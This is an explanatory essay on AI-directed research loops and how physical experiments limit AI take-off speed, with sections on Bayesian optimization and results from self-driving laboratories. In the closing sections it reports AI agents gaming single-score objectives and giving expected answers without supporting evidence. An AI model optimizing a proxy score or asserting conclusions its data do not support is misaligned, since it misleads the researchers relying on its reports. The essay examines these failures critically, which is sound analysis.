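# AI-directed research loops and the speed of AI take-off

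## What a research loop is and why take-off scenarios depend on it

An AI-directed research loop is a cycle in which an AI system proposes a hypothesis, chooses an experiment, has people or machines carry it out, reads the result and starts again. Such loops have become important because of a forecast that AI systems, a few years after taking over the work of improving AI, could develop technologies that would take human scientists many decades. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a version of this forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into "years or months". The forecast covers not only software but also medicines, materials, robots and power plants, which have to be physically made and tested. Whether it holds therefore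 depends in large part on how fast a research loop can run when one of its steps happens in a laboratory.

Suppose an AI system hypothesizes that a little more nickel would make a battery last longer. It orders a batch of test cells, a robot assembles them and repeatedly charges and discharges them, and the AI uses the measurements to pick the next recipe. This is one pass through a research loop, which consists of forming a hypothesis, choosing an experiment, running it, measuring the results and revising the hypothesis. The loop is closed if no human has to act during a pass. Its cycle time is how long one pass takes. If the AI needs a minute to choose a recipe and the charging takes three weeks, an AI that runs a thousand times faster shortens the cycle time by less than a minute. The charging is a physical bottleneck, a step that limits the loop however fast the AI runs because it requires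 time, material or equipment. A clinical trial that has to follow its patients for a year is another.

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and transforms the world. A fast take-off lasts months to a few years. For example, three years after AI matches the best human researchers, factories might be making machines that no engineer had imagined at the start. A slow take-off would look more like electrification, which took decades to spread through industry.

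Two kinds of acceleration could occur during a take-off. An intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. For example, each generation of models might design its successor in less time than the previous generation needed. A technology explosion is a large, sustained increase in the overall rate of technological progress, driven by AI systems that do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the scale by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would happen in late 1925, and astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

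The first kind of explosion need not immediately lead to the second, so it is hard to say how fast a take-off is. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that the classic measure, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, depends on two terms that are very hard to define. She prefers to measure progress in physical technologies such as batteries, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work in these fields, and asks how many years of progress they then make in each calendar year, counted at their average pace over the last twenty years. AI could become far more capable and barely register on this measure if it had not yet changed anything in fields like battery chemistry.

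### From Good's machine to PASTA

The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the cost, and that of "the baby Newton" for a little more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with progress far faster than any science had ever seen and giant strides in medicine every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it unlikely. An editor added in a closing note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence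 would need a very long time to make progress. That reservation still applies, although the editor's example, psychical research, is dated.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the better-known version of Good's argument, which dates from 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. An "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever need to make. The premise covers only design, but an invention must also be built and found to work, and the argument does not settle how long that would take.

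In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the speed of an intelligence explosion a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the intelligence of a system, $O$ is optimization power, the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and $R$ is recalcitrance, the difficulty of making it smarter. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out the argument as follows. At first, people supply nearly all of the optimization power, until a point Bostrom calls the crossover, when the system itself begins to supply most of it. If $O$ then grows in proportion to $I$, so that $O = cI$ for some constant $c$, and recalcitrance stays constant, the equation becomes $dI/dt = (c/R)\,I$ and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear.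 Bostrom thought that optimization power would rise steeply and that recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely. By "fast" he meant minutes to days, by "moderate" months or years, and by "slow" decades or centuries, so a two-year take-off, which most people would now call fast, was moderate in his terms.

The formula has no agreed unit for intelligence and yields no dates. A weakness that matters more for research loops is that recalcitrance combines problems that are hard to think through with steps that take a fixed time. Extra optimization power helps with the first kind of difficulty but does little for the second. For example, genetic enhancement of humans, one of the ways to raise intelligence that Bostrom surveys, can go no faster than children grow up. *Superintelligence 6* records a more general version of this objection from the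 writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes will soon limit it.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, moved the focus from intelligence to research itself. He asked when there would be a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), meaning an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He reasoned that innovation today is limited by a shortage of minds, and that the human population grows only slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, and some of their ideas would be for making more and better PASTA systems, which would have further ideas. Systems merely as good as humans at producing more of themselves would remove the shortage, so the argument doesn't require an intelligence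 explosion. It does require systems that can do essentially all the activities involved. Karnofsky mentioned that such a system might download papers, take notes, write instructions for new experiments and design manufacturing processes, all of which are desk work. A system that did only desk work would still depend on people or robots to run the experiments, and so would fall short of PASTA by his own definition.

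### Loops that improve the AI and loops that do not

Some research loops produce better AI, which then carries out the next pass. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using his company's in-house AI tools to produce about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. He could not have made nearly as many by himself. Future models will train on these tasks, and if the training makes them better at building practice tasks, the next thousand will come sooner or be more useful.

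In a research loop that finds drugs, the AI proposes a molecule, a laboratory tests it, and after many rounds and a clinical trial there is a treatment for, say, a kidney disease. The treatment helps patients but doesn't make the AI more capable, so the next drug will take about as long to develop. AI might make drug discovery much faster, but any further acceleration has to come from outside the loop, from better AI or more laboratories.

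Many products fall between these cases because they help research a little. A better microscope speeds up much of biology, but only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that most new technologies are at best a one-off multiplier on what researchers can do, and a one-off multiplier cannot sustain itself. *Superintelligence 6* gives rough numbers for a feedback loop too weak to notice. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

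The economist Robin Hanson described the general pattern in 2008, in the essay that opens his collected debate with Yudkowsky. Tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop. When the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, a whole set of tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson added that such bursts usually run out soon. So a loop that feeds back into AI will keep accelerating progress only if each round of improvement produces enough extra research to make the next round quicker still.

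The research loop for chip design partly resembles the one for software. A better chip gives AI developers more computation to train stronger models and run more copies of them, and those models can work on the next chip. But hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world, and a new design doesn't help AI until factories have produced it in quantity, a delay that more thinking can't remove. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, and they treat this as the main delay in the software loop. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but they estimate that factories would need about twelve months to produce as many chips as already exist.

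### The usual scenario in three stages

Most accounts of a fast take-off put these loops in a sequence, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe most fully. First, AI improves AI software, possibly without additional chips. Then a very large and fast-growing supply of AI researchers works on technology in general, leading to a technology explosion. Finally, in the industrial explosion, robots and AI systems build more robots, factories and power plants, so human labor no longer limits how fast industry can grow.

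The experiments in the first stage are training runs and tests on computers. These can take days or months and a lot of computing power, but nobody has to grow a cell culture or wait for a patient to recover. Part of this stage has already begun. The evaluation organization METR spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's overall rate of progress on well-scoped tasks was twice what it had been a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to the company's use of AI in its own research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who reports the finding in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His forecast is about expertise, and even if he is right, experts in many of these fields spend much of their time waiting for results.

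Physical experiments first matter at the second stage, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to slow progress. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, and some, such as human drug trials, can't be sped up. Research also needs equipment and pilot plants, without which additional thinking becomes less and less useful. They therefore expect progress to accelerate most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in drug development or high-energy physics, but still enough overall to fit a century of progress into a decade. At the third stage, most of the work is physical. People would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots, so growth would start fairly gradually even on this optimistic account.

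Whether AI transforms software before physical technology is open to dispute, and Cotra shows how much the answer affects take-off. In the classic fast view, software improvements alone make AI vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. That AI then takes only months, weeks or even days to create things like molecular nanotechnology, which would have taken humans centuries. This leaves almost no time for experiments. A technology that required twenty week-long experiments in succession would take twenty weeks to develop, no matter who designed them. In what Cotra calls the slow view, software is not enough, and the feedback starts only once AI and robots have also automated the physical side of making AI, including chip factories. Physical limits therefore apply from the first stage. Even so, "slow" here means a few years from automated science to an unrecognizable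 world. Cotra suspects that many skeptics expect no take-off at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or just keep it from stagnating.

The step from the first stage to the second also assumes that an AI that is excellent at AI research would do well in other fields. Such an AI has shown that it can write code, run computational experiments and manage computing resources. Some of the experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe found it self-evident that it would succeed at many other things too. Others thought it would first need costly data and a good deal of trial and error in each new field. Toner and colleagues single out the need for serial experimentation, in which each trial depends on the result of the one before, as a main point of disagreement. Simulation might reduce that need, as might the automated laboratories now appearing in materials science,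 but in many fields it is not yet clear how much either will help. If they help little, AI companies could automate their own research well before the world outside sees much new technology.

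## How a closed loop of hypothesis and experiment works

*Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in which a two-armed robot cleans dyed wastewater. An electric current through the water produces reactive molecules that attack the dye, and software adjusts five settings, including the voltage and the acidity, to get the water as clear as possible. This is a self-driving laboratory, meaning automated equipment coupled to software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. Its loop was closed because it completed fifteen runs, in about 45 hours, without anyone stepping in.

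### One pass through the loop

Each pass through the loop begins with existing knowledge, such as earlier results or the published literature, which the system uses to produce one or more hypotheses. In the wastewater laboratory, each hypothesis predicts how clear the water will be at some combination of settings. A more ambitious hypothesis might link a gene to a chemical reaction in the cell. Ross King, who helped build the first robot scientists, describes how this step can go wrong in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A language model may present a known idea as new, or invent a mechanism that makes no physical sense, because plausible sentences are often false. A system with a narrower vocabulary may be unable to express the right hypothesis.

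Next, the software chooses an experiment that the equipment can run, based on the hypotheses and the remaining budget. A bad choice wastes a run on an experiment that would give the same result whichever hypothesis was right.

The chosen experiment then has to be translated into instructions for machines. Written protocols are often too vague for this. King cites a yeast protocol that specifies shaking the culture overnight but not the shaker's speed or the number of hours. Engineers therefore use formal languages that specify every quantity, and software compiles the protocol into commands for each device. In the wastewater laboratory, some instruments accept commands directly, the software operates others through their on-screen menus, and the robot's arms handle the beakers and electrodes. Translation fails if the protocol needs a reagent that is out of stock, or if "mix" means stirring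 on one machine and shaking on another and the difference matters.

Execution turns the commands into a physical sample, which may differ from the one the software specified. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. A robot is instructed to dispense 200 microlitres, but half the time it dispenses 188. The reaction works at 200 and fails at 188. Software that stores only the instructed volume will record that the recipe works half the time, which is true for this robot but doesn't help a laboratory with a more accurate pipette. Weighing each dose would solve the problem.

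Measurement turns the sample into data. The wastewater laboratory shines light through the water and records how much gets through. Instruments drift and samples degrade, and even an accurate reading may not capture what the researchers care about. Chen and colleagues point out that clear water shows that the dye has lost its color, but does not by itself prove that the dye has fully broken down.

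In the update step, the system has to work out what kind of result it has before it revises its hypotheses. A reaction may yield no product because the recipe is bad or because the robot dropped the tube, and only the first is evidence against the recipe. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between valid negative results, failed executions and inconclusive readings. Software that scores every failure as zero will confuse recipes that don't work with recipes that are hard to carry out.

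Finally, the system decides whether to run another experiment by weighing what it might learn against the cost. The wastewater software instead stops after a set number of runs. For eight runs the share of light passing through the water stayed between 86 and 88 percent. It reached 89 percent in the fourteenth run and jumped to 99.7 percent in the fifteenth and last. The jump could be a discovery or a mistake, but no run repeated the recipe to check. Stopping too late is also a risk, since a system that keeps testing until it gets the desired result will eventually get it by chance.

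### Choosing the next experiment

The five settings in the wastewater laboratory allow more than 200 million combinations. Self-driving laboratories usually search such spaces by Bayesian optimization, which uses a surrogate model and an acquisition function. The surrogate model is a statistical approximation of the experiment that is quick to compute. For each untried combination $x$, it gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The acquisition function combines $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ into a score, and the software runs the experiment with the highest score.

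The most widely used surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. A common formula for how closely the results at two settings $x$ and $x'$ are related is

$$k(x,x') = c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the variance expected before any testing and $\ell$ is the distance over which results stay closely related. After some tests with results $\mathbf{y}$, the predictions are

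$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = c - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+s^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here $m$ is the result expected beforehand, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the values of $k$ between $x$ and each tested setting, and $\mathbf{K}$ holds the same values for every pair of tested settings. $s^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. A better result than expected raises the predictions for nearby settings, and uncertainty grows with distance from the settings already tested.

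Chen and colleagues use an acquisition function called the upper confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the balance between exploiting, which means testing where the prediction is good, and exploring, which means testing where the model is unsure. Another popular choice is the expected improvement over the best result so far, $y_{\text{best}}$:

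$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x)-y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma(x)}$$

$\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. The formula gives the average amount by which the new result would beat the old record, counting any result below the record as zero improvement.

Suppose a battery laboratory wants to know whether to put 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 percent of an additive into its cells. Each test takes three weeks and measures how much of its capacity a cell keeps. Beforehand the laboratory expects 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It sets $\ell$ to one percentage point of additive and ignores measurement noise. Two starting tests give 70 percent of capacity with 1 percent additive, and 76 percent with 2 percent. With $\beta = 2$, the next three rounds look like this:

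| Round | Additive | Prediction $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Score $\mu+2\sigma$ | Result if tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 75.0 | 7.4 | 89.8 | |
| 1 | 4% | 71.2 | 9.9 | 91.0 | 82 |
| 1 | 5% | 70.1 | 10.0 | 90.1 | |
| 2 | 3% | 80.5 | 5.4 | 91.3 | |
| 2 | 5% | 76.8 | 7.9 | 92.6 | 75 |
| 3 | 3% | 81.0 | 4.9 | 90.8 | 85 |

In the first round the best prediction is for 3 percent, but 4 percent scores higher because the model's prediction for it is less certain. The test of 4 percent goes well, which raises the predictions on both sides. In the second round 5 percent scores highest for the same reason, but its test goes badly. Only 3 percent is left. The model predicts 81.0 for it, slightly below the record of 82, but the expected improvement is 1.5 points because the result could easily turn out higher. Whether that justifies three more weeks depends on what a better battery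 is worth. The laboratory runs the test and finds its best recipe.

With $\beta = 1$, the software would have tested 3 percent first and found that recipe six weeks earlier. If the best recipe had been at 5 percent, the more cautious setting might have taken longer. The ideal $\beta$ depends on where the best recipe is, so nobody can know it before finding that recipe.

Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting, but a scientist may instead want to understand how a whole system behaves. Active learning suits that goal better because it chooses the experiments that would most improve the model, even if their results will be poor. King's example is a method that chose which drug combinations to test and made useful predictions after trying about 4 percent of the possible experiments.

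### Robot scientists, optimizers and language-model agents

The robot scientist Adam, designed in 2004, tested explicit hypotheses about which yeast genes are responsible for particular chemical reactions. It generated these hypotheses from a computer model of its subject, according to Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. It then ran growth experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses and revised the probability of each one. *Representation of research hypotheses*, by Adam's builders, lists the equipment, which included a freezer, three incubators and three robot arms and could start about a thousand experiments a day.

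For a system like Adam, a good experiment is one whose outcome the rival hypotheses disagree about. Eight hypotheses take three experiments to settle if each experiment rules out half of those left, but as many as seven if each rules out only one. King writes the ideal strategy as

$$V(H) = \min_{e}\Big[c(e) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid e, H)\,V(H_{e,o})\Big]$$

where $V(H)$ is the lowest expected cost of deciding between the hypotheses $H$, $c(e)$ is the cost of experiment $e$, and $H_{e,o}$ is the state of the hypotheses after outcome $o$. Solving this exactly takes too much computation in general, so real systems use shortcuts, such as running the experiment that should reduce uncertainty most.

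Adam identified twelve genes, and later manual experiments confirmed its conclusions, according to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*. Adam could discover only what its logic could express and its growth tests could detect, but each finding was a statement about how yeast works, with a record of the evidence for it.

Its successor Eve, reported in 2015, looked for drugs. It used the results so far to predict which compounds to try next, instead of testing every compound in a collection. King considers Eve the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, most of which are optimizers. An optimizer can find a better compound or recipe with few experiments and without a theory of why it works. But it can search only the options that people have defined for it. The wastewater laboratory could find the best voltage, but it would never try a different electrode material, because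 the material isn't one of its five settings.

Language models can suggest explanations that nobody listed in advance. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), a small language model drafts many possible mechanisms, and a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis and several rivals. The system then runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most, much as Adam would. After each result, it refits the candidates and checks whether the leading one still holds up on resampled data. If it does, the system refines the details. Kabra and colleagues tested it on 57 simulated enzyme reactions, where it had to work out which of several conditions mattered and find the equation for the reaction rate. It found the right equation 35.1 percent of the time, more often than earlier methods. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards. The task was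 also easier than laboratory work in one respect, because simulated experiments have no physical accidents such as spills.

Other agents write protocols. King describes agents that extract a chemical procedure from a published paper, translate it into a programming language for chemistry, correct any operations the equipment can't perform and send it to a robot. Such an agent could in principle investigate anything the laboratory can handle, but King finds that these agents mostly recombine procedures people have already described. Instruments like the microscope opened up new fields by making new kinds of measurement possible, and none of these agents can yet be relied on to invent one.

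### What people still do

King grades the autonomy of research systems from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI is an ordinary tool. A level 1 system performs one task, such as analyzing data, and a level 2 system links several tasks but needs people to step in repeatedly. A level 3 system closes the loop, but people choose the question and the set of possible experiments. A level 4 system would also formulate its own smaller questions within a broad field, and a level 5 system would identify important problems for itself and create new concepts and methods. The wastewater laboratory is at level 3 on this scale.

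Xu and colleagues doubt that one scale can capture the differences. In one lab, a scripted robot may prepare and measure samples while a person chooses the experiments. In another, an optimizer may choose the experiments while a person does the pipetting. It is hard to say which lab is more autonomous. They prefer to record separately who or what handles the sample, prepares it, selects the experiment, takes the measurement, interprets it and confirms the claim. The list leaves out who sets the objective, because in their framework people always do.

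Setting the objective takes little time compared with the experiments, which can occupy a laboratory for months. Chen and colleagues chose the dye, the five settings and the measure of success once, before fifteen runs. Repairs, however, can interrupt any pass through the loop. King notes that even in automated laboratories technicians often load plates, open packages, replace pipette tips and fix faults. If the tips run out at midnight, the loop stops until a technician replaces them in the morning, however fast the software is.

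Unexpected results can also hold up the loop. When a prediction fails, the cause may be a wrong hypothesis, a contaminated sample, a faulty instrument or a mistaken analysis. An experiment always tests many assumptions at once, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. A good scientist might next run a control, an experiment with a known outcome, to check the equipment. King reports early systems that detect and correct some of their own errors, but he says higher autonomy still requires other abilities, including telling a failed theory from a failed experiment.

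People also decide when a result counts as an explanation. In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Zenil, Tegner and colleagues, including King, expect AI to propose hypotheses too intricate for human intuition. Scientists may then have to trust methods for their useful results without fully understanding how the methods work. The group recommends graded autonomy, in which systems run the loop at machine speed but stay tied to human priorities and to mechanisms people can verify.

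### Is a closed workflow closed science?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* that a system can complete every step of research without producing anything that deserves to count as science. They think its results deserve to count only if they are judged against several goals instead of a single score, pass checks independent of the system, and reach other researchers who can dispute and reuse them. They examined 21 systems built on language models, most of which do their research entirely on computers. Seventeen kept or discarded ideas based on one score, and fifteen relied on checks from within the system, such as reviews by a similar model. Nineteen ended with a score or a paper and had no established way for outsiders to challenge the findings.

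A loop that optimizes a single score tends to find ways to raise it that have little to do with the original goal. A second AI model used as a check may fail to detect this, because models trained on similar data can share blind spots.

Wang and colleagues also answer objections they expect from people who build such systems. One is that independent checks are too slow to run on every pass. They agree, and ask for such checks only when a result becomes a claim. Another is that human science also relies on crude measures and imperfect peer review. They accept this too, but add that human laboratories differ in their methods and incentives, so one laboratory may catch another's mistake. A single loop that does everything quickly lacks this protection unless someone designs it in.

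The criticism is weaker against loops that include a real laboratory. Wang and colleagues single out Robin, a system that proposes drugs and accepts a candidate only after laboratory tests confirm it. These tests on cell cultures are an independent check because their results don't come from the language model's training data. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a system may run the protocol correctly, obtain a valid measurement and still have asked the wrong question. And if a finding must also win acceptance from human researchers, part of the process will run at human speed.

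Another criticism is that AI agents often fail at the updating step. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on scientific tasks in eight fields. In 68 percent of the records examined, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Agents revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 percent. The underlying model's reasoning ability explained far more of the variation in success than the software around it, so the paper concluded that better software alone could not fix the problem. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the reasoning steps.

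The weakness has not gone away, however. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) tested agents on biological data after removing the evidence for the expected answer. The agents often noticed that the evidence was missing, but the Claude agents still gave the expected answer often enough to earn 77 percent of the credit. Many agents kept to that answer even when the data pointed to a different one.

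Some builders have responded by making the updating step explicit. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes an agent that registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported once its probability reaches 0.8, and refuted once it falls to 0.2. The paper compares this agent with one that used the same model, GPT-5.5, but only made plans and carried them out. The planning agent spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. The agent with the register regularly revised its beliefs in response to evidence, and it abandoned some plausible ideas, including a textbook mechanism whose probability fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

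This suggests that the surrounding software can matter more than Ríos-García and colleagues found, although the comparison rests on three runs of each agent. The experiments were also calculations, so there were no physical samples to spoil. The agent assigns probabilities to its own hypotheses, and none that started above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may have tested them too gently.

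## What autonomous laboratories have achieved

In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot, an arm on a wheeled base, that could do chemistry in a laboratory built for people. For eight days it carried samples between instruments to find a mixture that would produce as much hydrogen as possible from water under light. People had set this goal and picked the possible ingredients, and software chose each batch of recipes by Bayesian optimization. After 688 experiments in a space of ten variables, the robot had found mixtures about six times as active as the first ones it tried. The factor of six does not compare these mixtures with the best catalysts of the time.

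In 2023, Berkeley's A-Lab took on the harder task of making compounds that existed only as computer predictions. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the product with X-rays. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the one the predicted compound should give, and tries another recipe if the two don't match. The lab's builders reported in *Nature* that it made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days.

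### The dispute over A-Lab's compounds

Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The problems included unreliable automated analysis of the X-ray patterns and disorder in the materials. A prediction may place the atoms of two metals in a regular alternating arrangement, while in the real powder they are distributed randomly over the same positions. Chemists may have known the disordered compound for decades, and its X-ray pattern can be so similar to that of the predicted compound that software misidentifies it as the new one.

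The *Nature* paper was later corrected, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). Chemistry World reports that a co-author acknowledged humans would certainly have done the work better, but said A-Lab was not supposed to replace the discovery process with AI agents and still needed a human in the loop.

Nobody disputed that A-Lab's robots had made and scanned dozens of powders in a little over two weeks, but critics questioned whether its software had identified them correctly. If a crystallographer has to check each diffraction pattern before the result can be trusted, A-Lab can't establish new compounds faster than crystallographers can check them, even with more furnaces.

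### Yeast, proteins and eye disease

A-Lab received its targets from outside, but a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generates its own hypotheses. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A program searches a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for logical rules, and a statistical model links these rules to the levels of amino acids in different strains. One rule connects poor tolerance of lithium with low levels of arginine, which suggests that extra arginine would help the cells tolerate lithium. Language-model agents then design an experiment and translate it into machine instructions. Robots grow the yeast, track its growth and measure the chemicals inside the cells. The equipment includes an updated version of Eve, the drug-discovery robot, according to the university's announcement,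 *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

The software produced 1,933 hypotheses, and the group reports results for nine, including one that it tested on data it already had. In three cases the yeast's resistance to a stress changed in the predicted direction, and a control experiment with a different nutrient indicated that the effect was specific. Arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made a compound called spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate partly protected the yeast against formic acid. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53 percent, and each millimole of arginine per liter alone reduced it by 2.5 percent. When the two were combined, each millimole of arginine per liter reduced growth by 19 percent beyond these separate effects. Lysine had a specific effect, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. The remaining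 results were inconclusive or not specific.

The aminoadipate hypothesis came from measurements the laboratory had made while testing an earlier hypothesis, so the system used what it learned from one pass in another. The prediction about growth was correct, but the level of aminoadipate inside the cells fell when it should have risen, so the reason for the protection is still unclear.

The loop was not fully closed, because people prepared stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates, carried files between machines that were not on a network, and checked that the proposed experiments were safe. Both researchers whom Wik interviewed expect such systems to assist scientists for now, mainly by taking over routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. The laboratory reported on fewer than one in 200 of the ideas it had generated, so generating ideas faster would have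 made little difference.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, took the opposite approach in early 2026, running a huge number of experiments on a narrow question. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's equipment to look for cheaper ways to make proteins in a test tube, using cells' molecular machinery instead of living cells. After more than 36,000 different reactions, the cost of making protein was 40 percent below a published benchmark, Scientific American reports. The campaign took six rounds, according to Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, so GPT-5 saw results and chose again only a handful of times, with an average of about 6,000 reactions per round. It is unclear from the benchmark comparison how much of the saving came from good choices and how much from the number of reactions. Testing a conventional optimizer with the same equipment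 and number of rounds would provide a useful comparison.

Other systems leave the laboratory work to people. Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells behind the retina clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. Researchers tested the drugs on cells and gave Robin the data to analyze. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for another eye disease. Google's Co-Scientist also proposes hypotheses for researchers to test, including new uses for existing drugs.

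In a commentary on both systems, Elemento notes that the hypotheses that held up in the laboratory mostly recombine published facts, such as the known effects of a drug and a known biological pathway. Clinical Laboratory International, which reports the commentary, adds that Robin's developers regard its outputs as hypotheses that still need the usual preclinical and clinical tests. Recombination can still be valuable, because a drug with a good safety record may reach patients for a new use sooner than a new molecule would. But Robin's success was in cell cultures, which does not show that its proposed treatment for blindness would work in eyes.

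### Fewer experiments or faster science?

The usual measure of how much a self-driving laboratory helps is the acceleration factor:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{AL}}$ is the number of experiments the laboratory's algorithm needs to reach a certain result, and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number needed by a reference method, usually random choice. Suppose 1 percent of all possible recipes are good enough. The chance that $n$ random recipes all miss is $0.99^n$, which falls to one half at about 69 recipes. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12 recipes.

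*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published values and found a median of six, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The values tended to be higher for problems with more variables. This makes sense because the number of possible recipes grows rapidly as variables are added, so a random search wastes more of its tests.

Only seven of the 33 values came from laboratories that carried out physical experiments with both methods. In most of the others, the algorithm chose from a table of completed experiments or from a computer model. Such comparisons are cheap and repeatable, but they limit the algorithm to what is in the table and leave out physical failures such as dropped samples.

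The factor also depends on the target. Adesiji and colleagues list two figures for a laboratory that was looking for tough 3D structures. Its algorithm was 18 times as efficient as a systematic grid of tests by one definition of success, and 56 times by another. An algorithm's lead over random choice, measured by the best result each has found, tends to peak after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrink, because a random search will also find the good recipes given enough tests.

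A scientist is a more relevant baseline than random search, however, because scientists don't choose experiments at random. Only two of the 33 values involve human choice, and both are 1.3. In one, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature in a simulated synthesis, and the algorithm needed ten. The other compares people with random search, so it doesn't measure an optimizer.

Another study in the review compared an optimizer with 50 expert chemists at choosing conditions for a reaction with ten variables, using results from earlier experiments. The chemists did better at first, with yields 15 percent higher over the first five choices. By the fifteenth choice, the optimizer had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Experience seems to help most when there are few data, which favors people in fields where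 experiments are too expensive to run even fifteen.

Even a large acceleration factor may not save any time. Suppose the 69 random recipes are for batteries, and each test takes three weeks. A laboratory with 69 test stands can run all the tests at once and finish in three weeks. The algorithm needs only 12 tests, but if it waits for each result before choosing the next recipe, it will take 36 weeks. It would use 57 fewer batteries but finish almost eight months later. Most self-driving laboratories reduce the delay by testing several recipes per round, which means choosing them with less information. If there is only one test stand, fewer experiments do mean an earlier answer.

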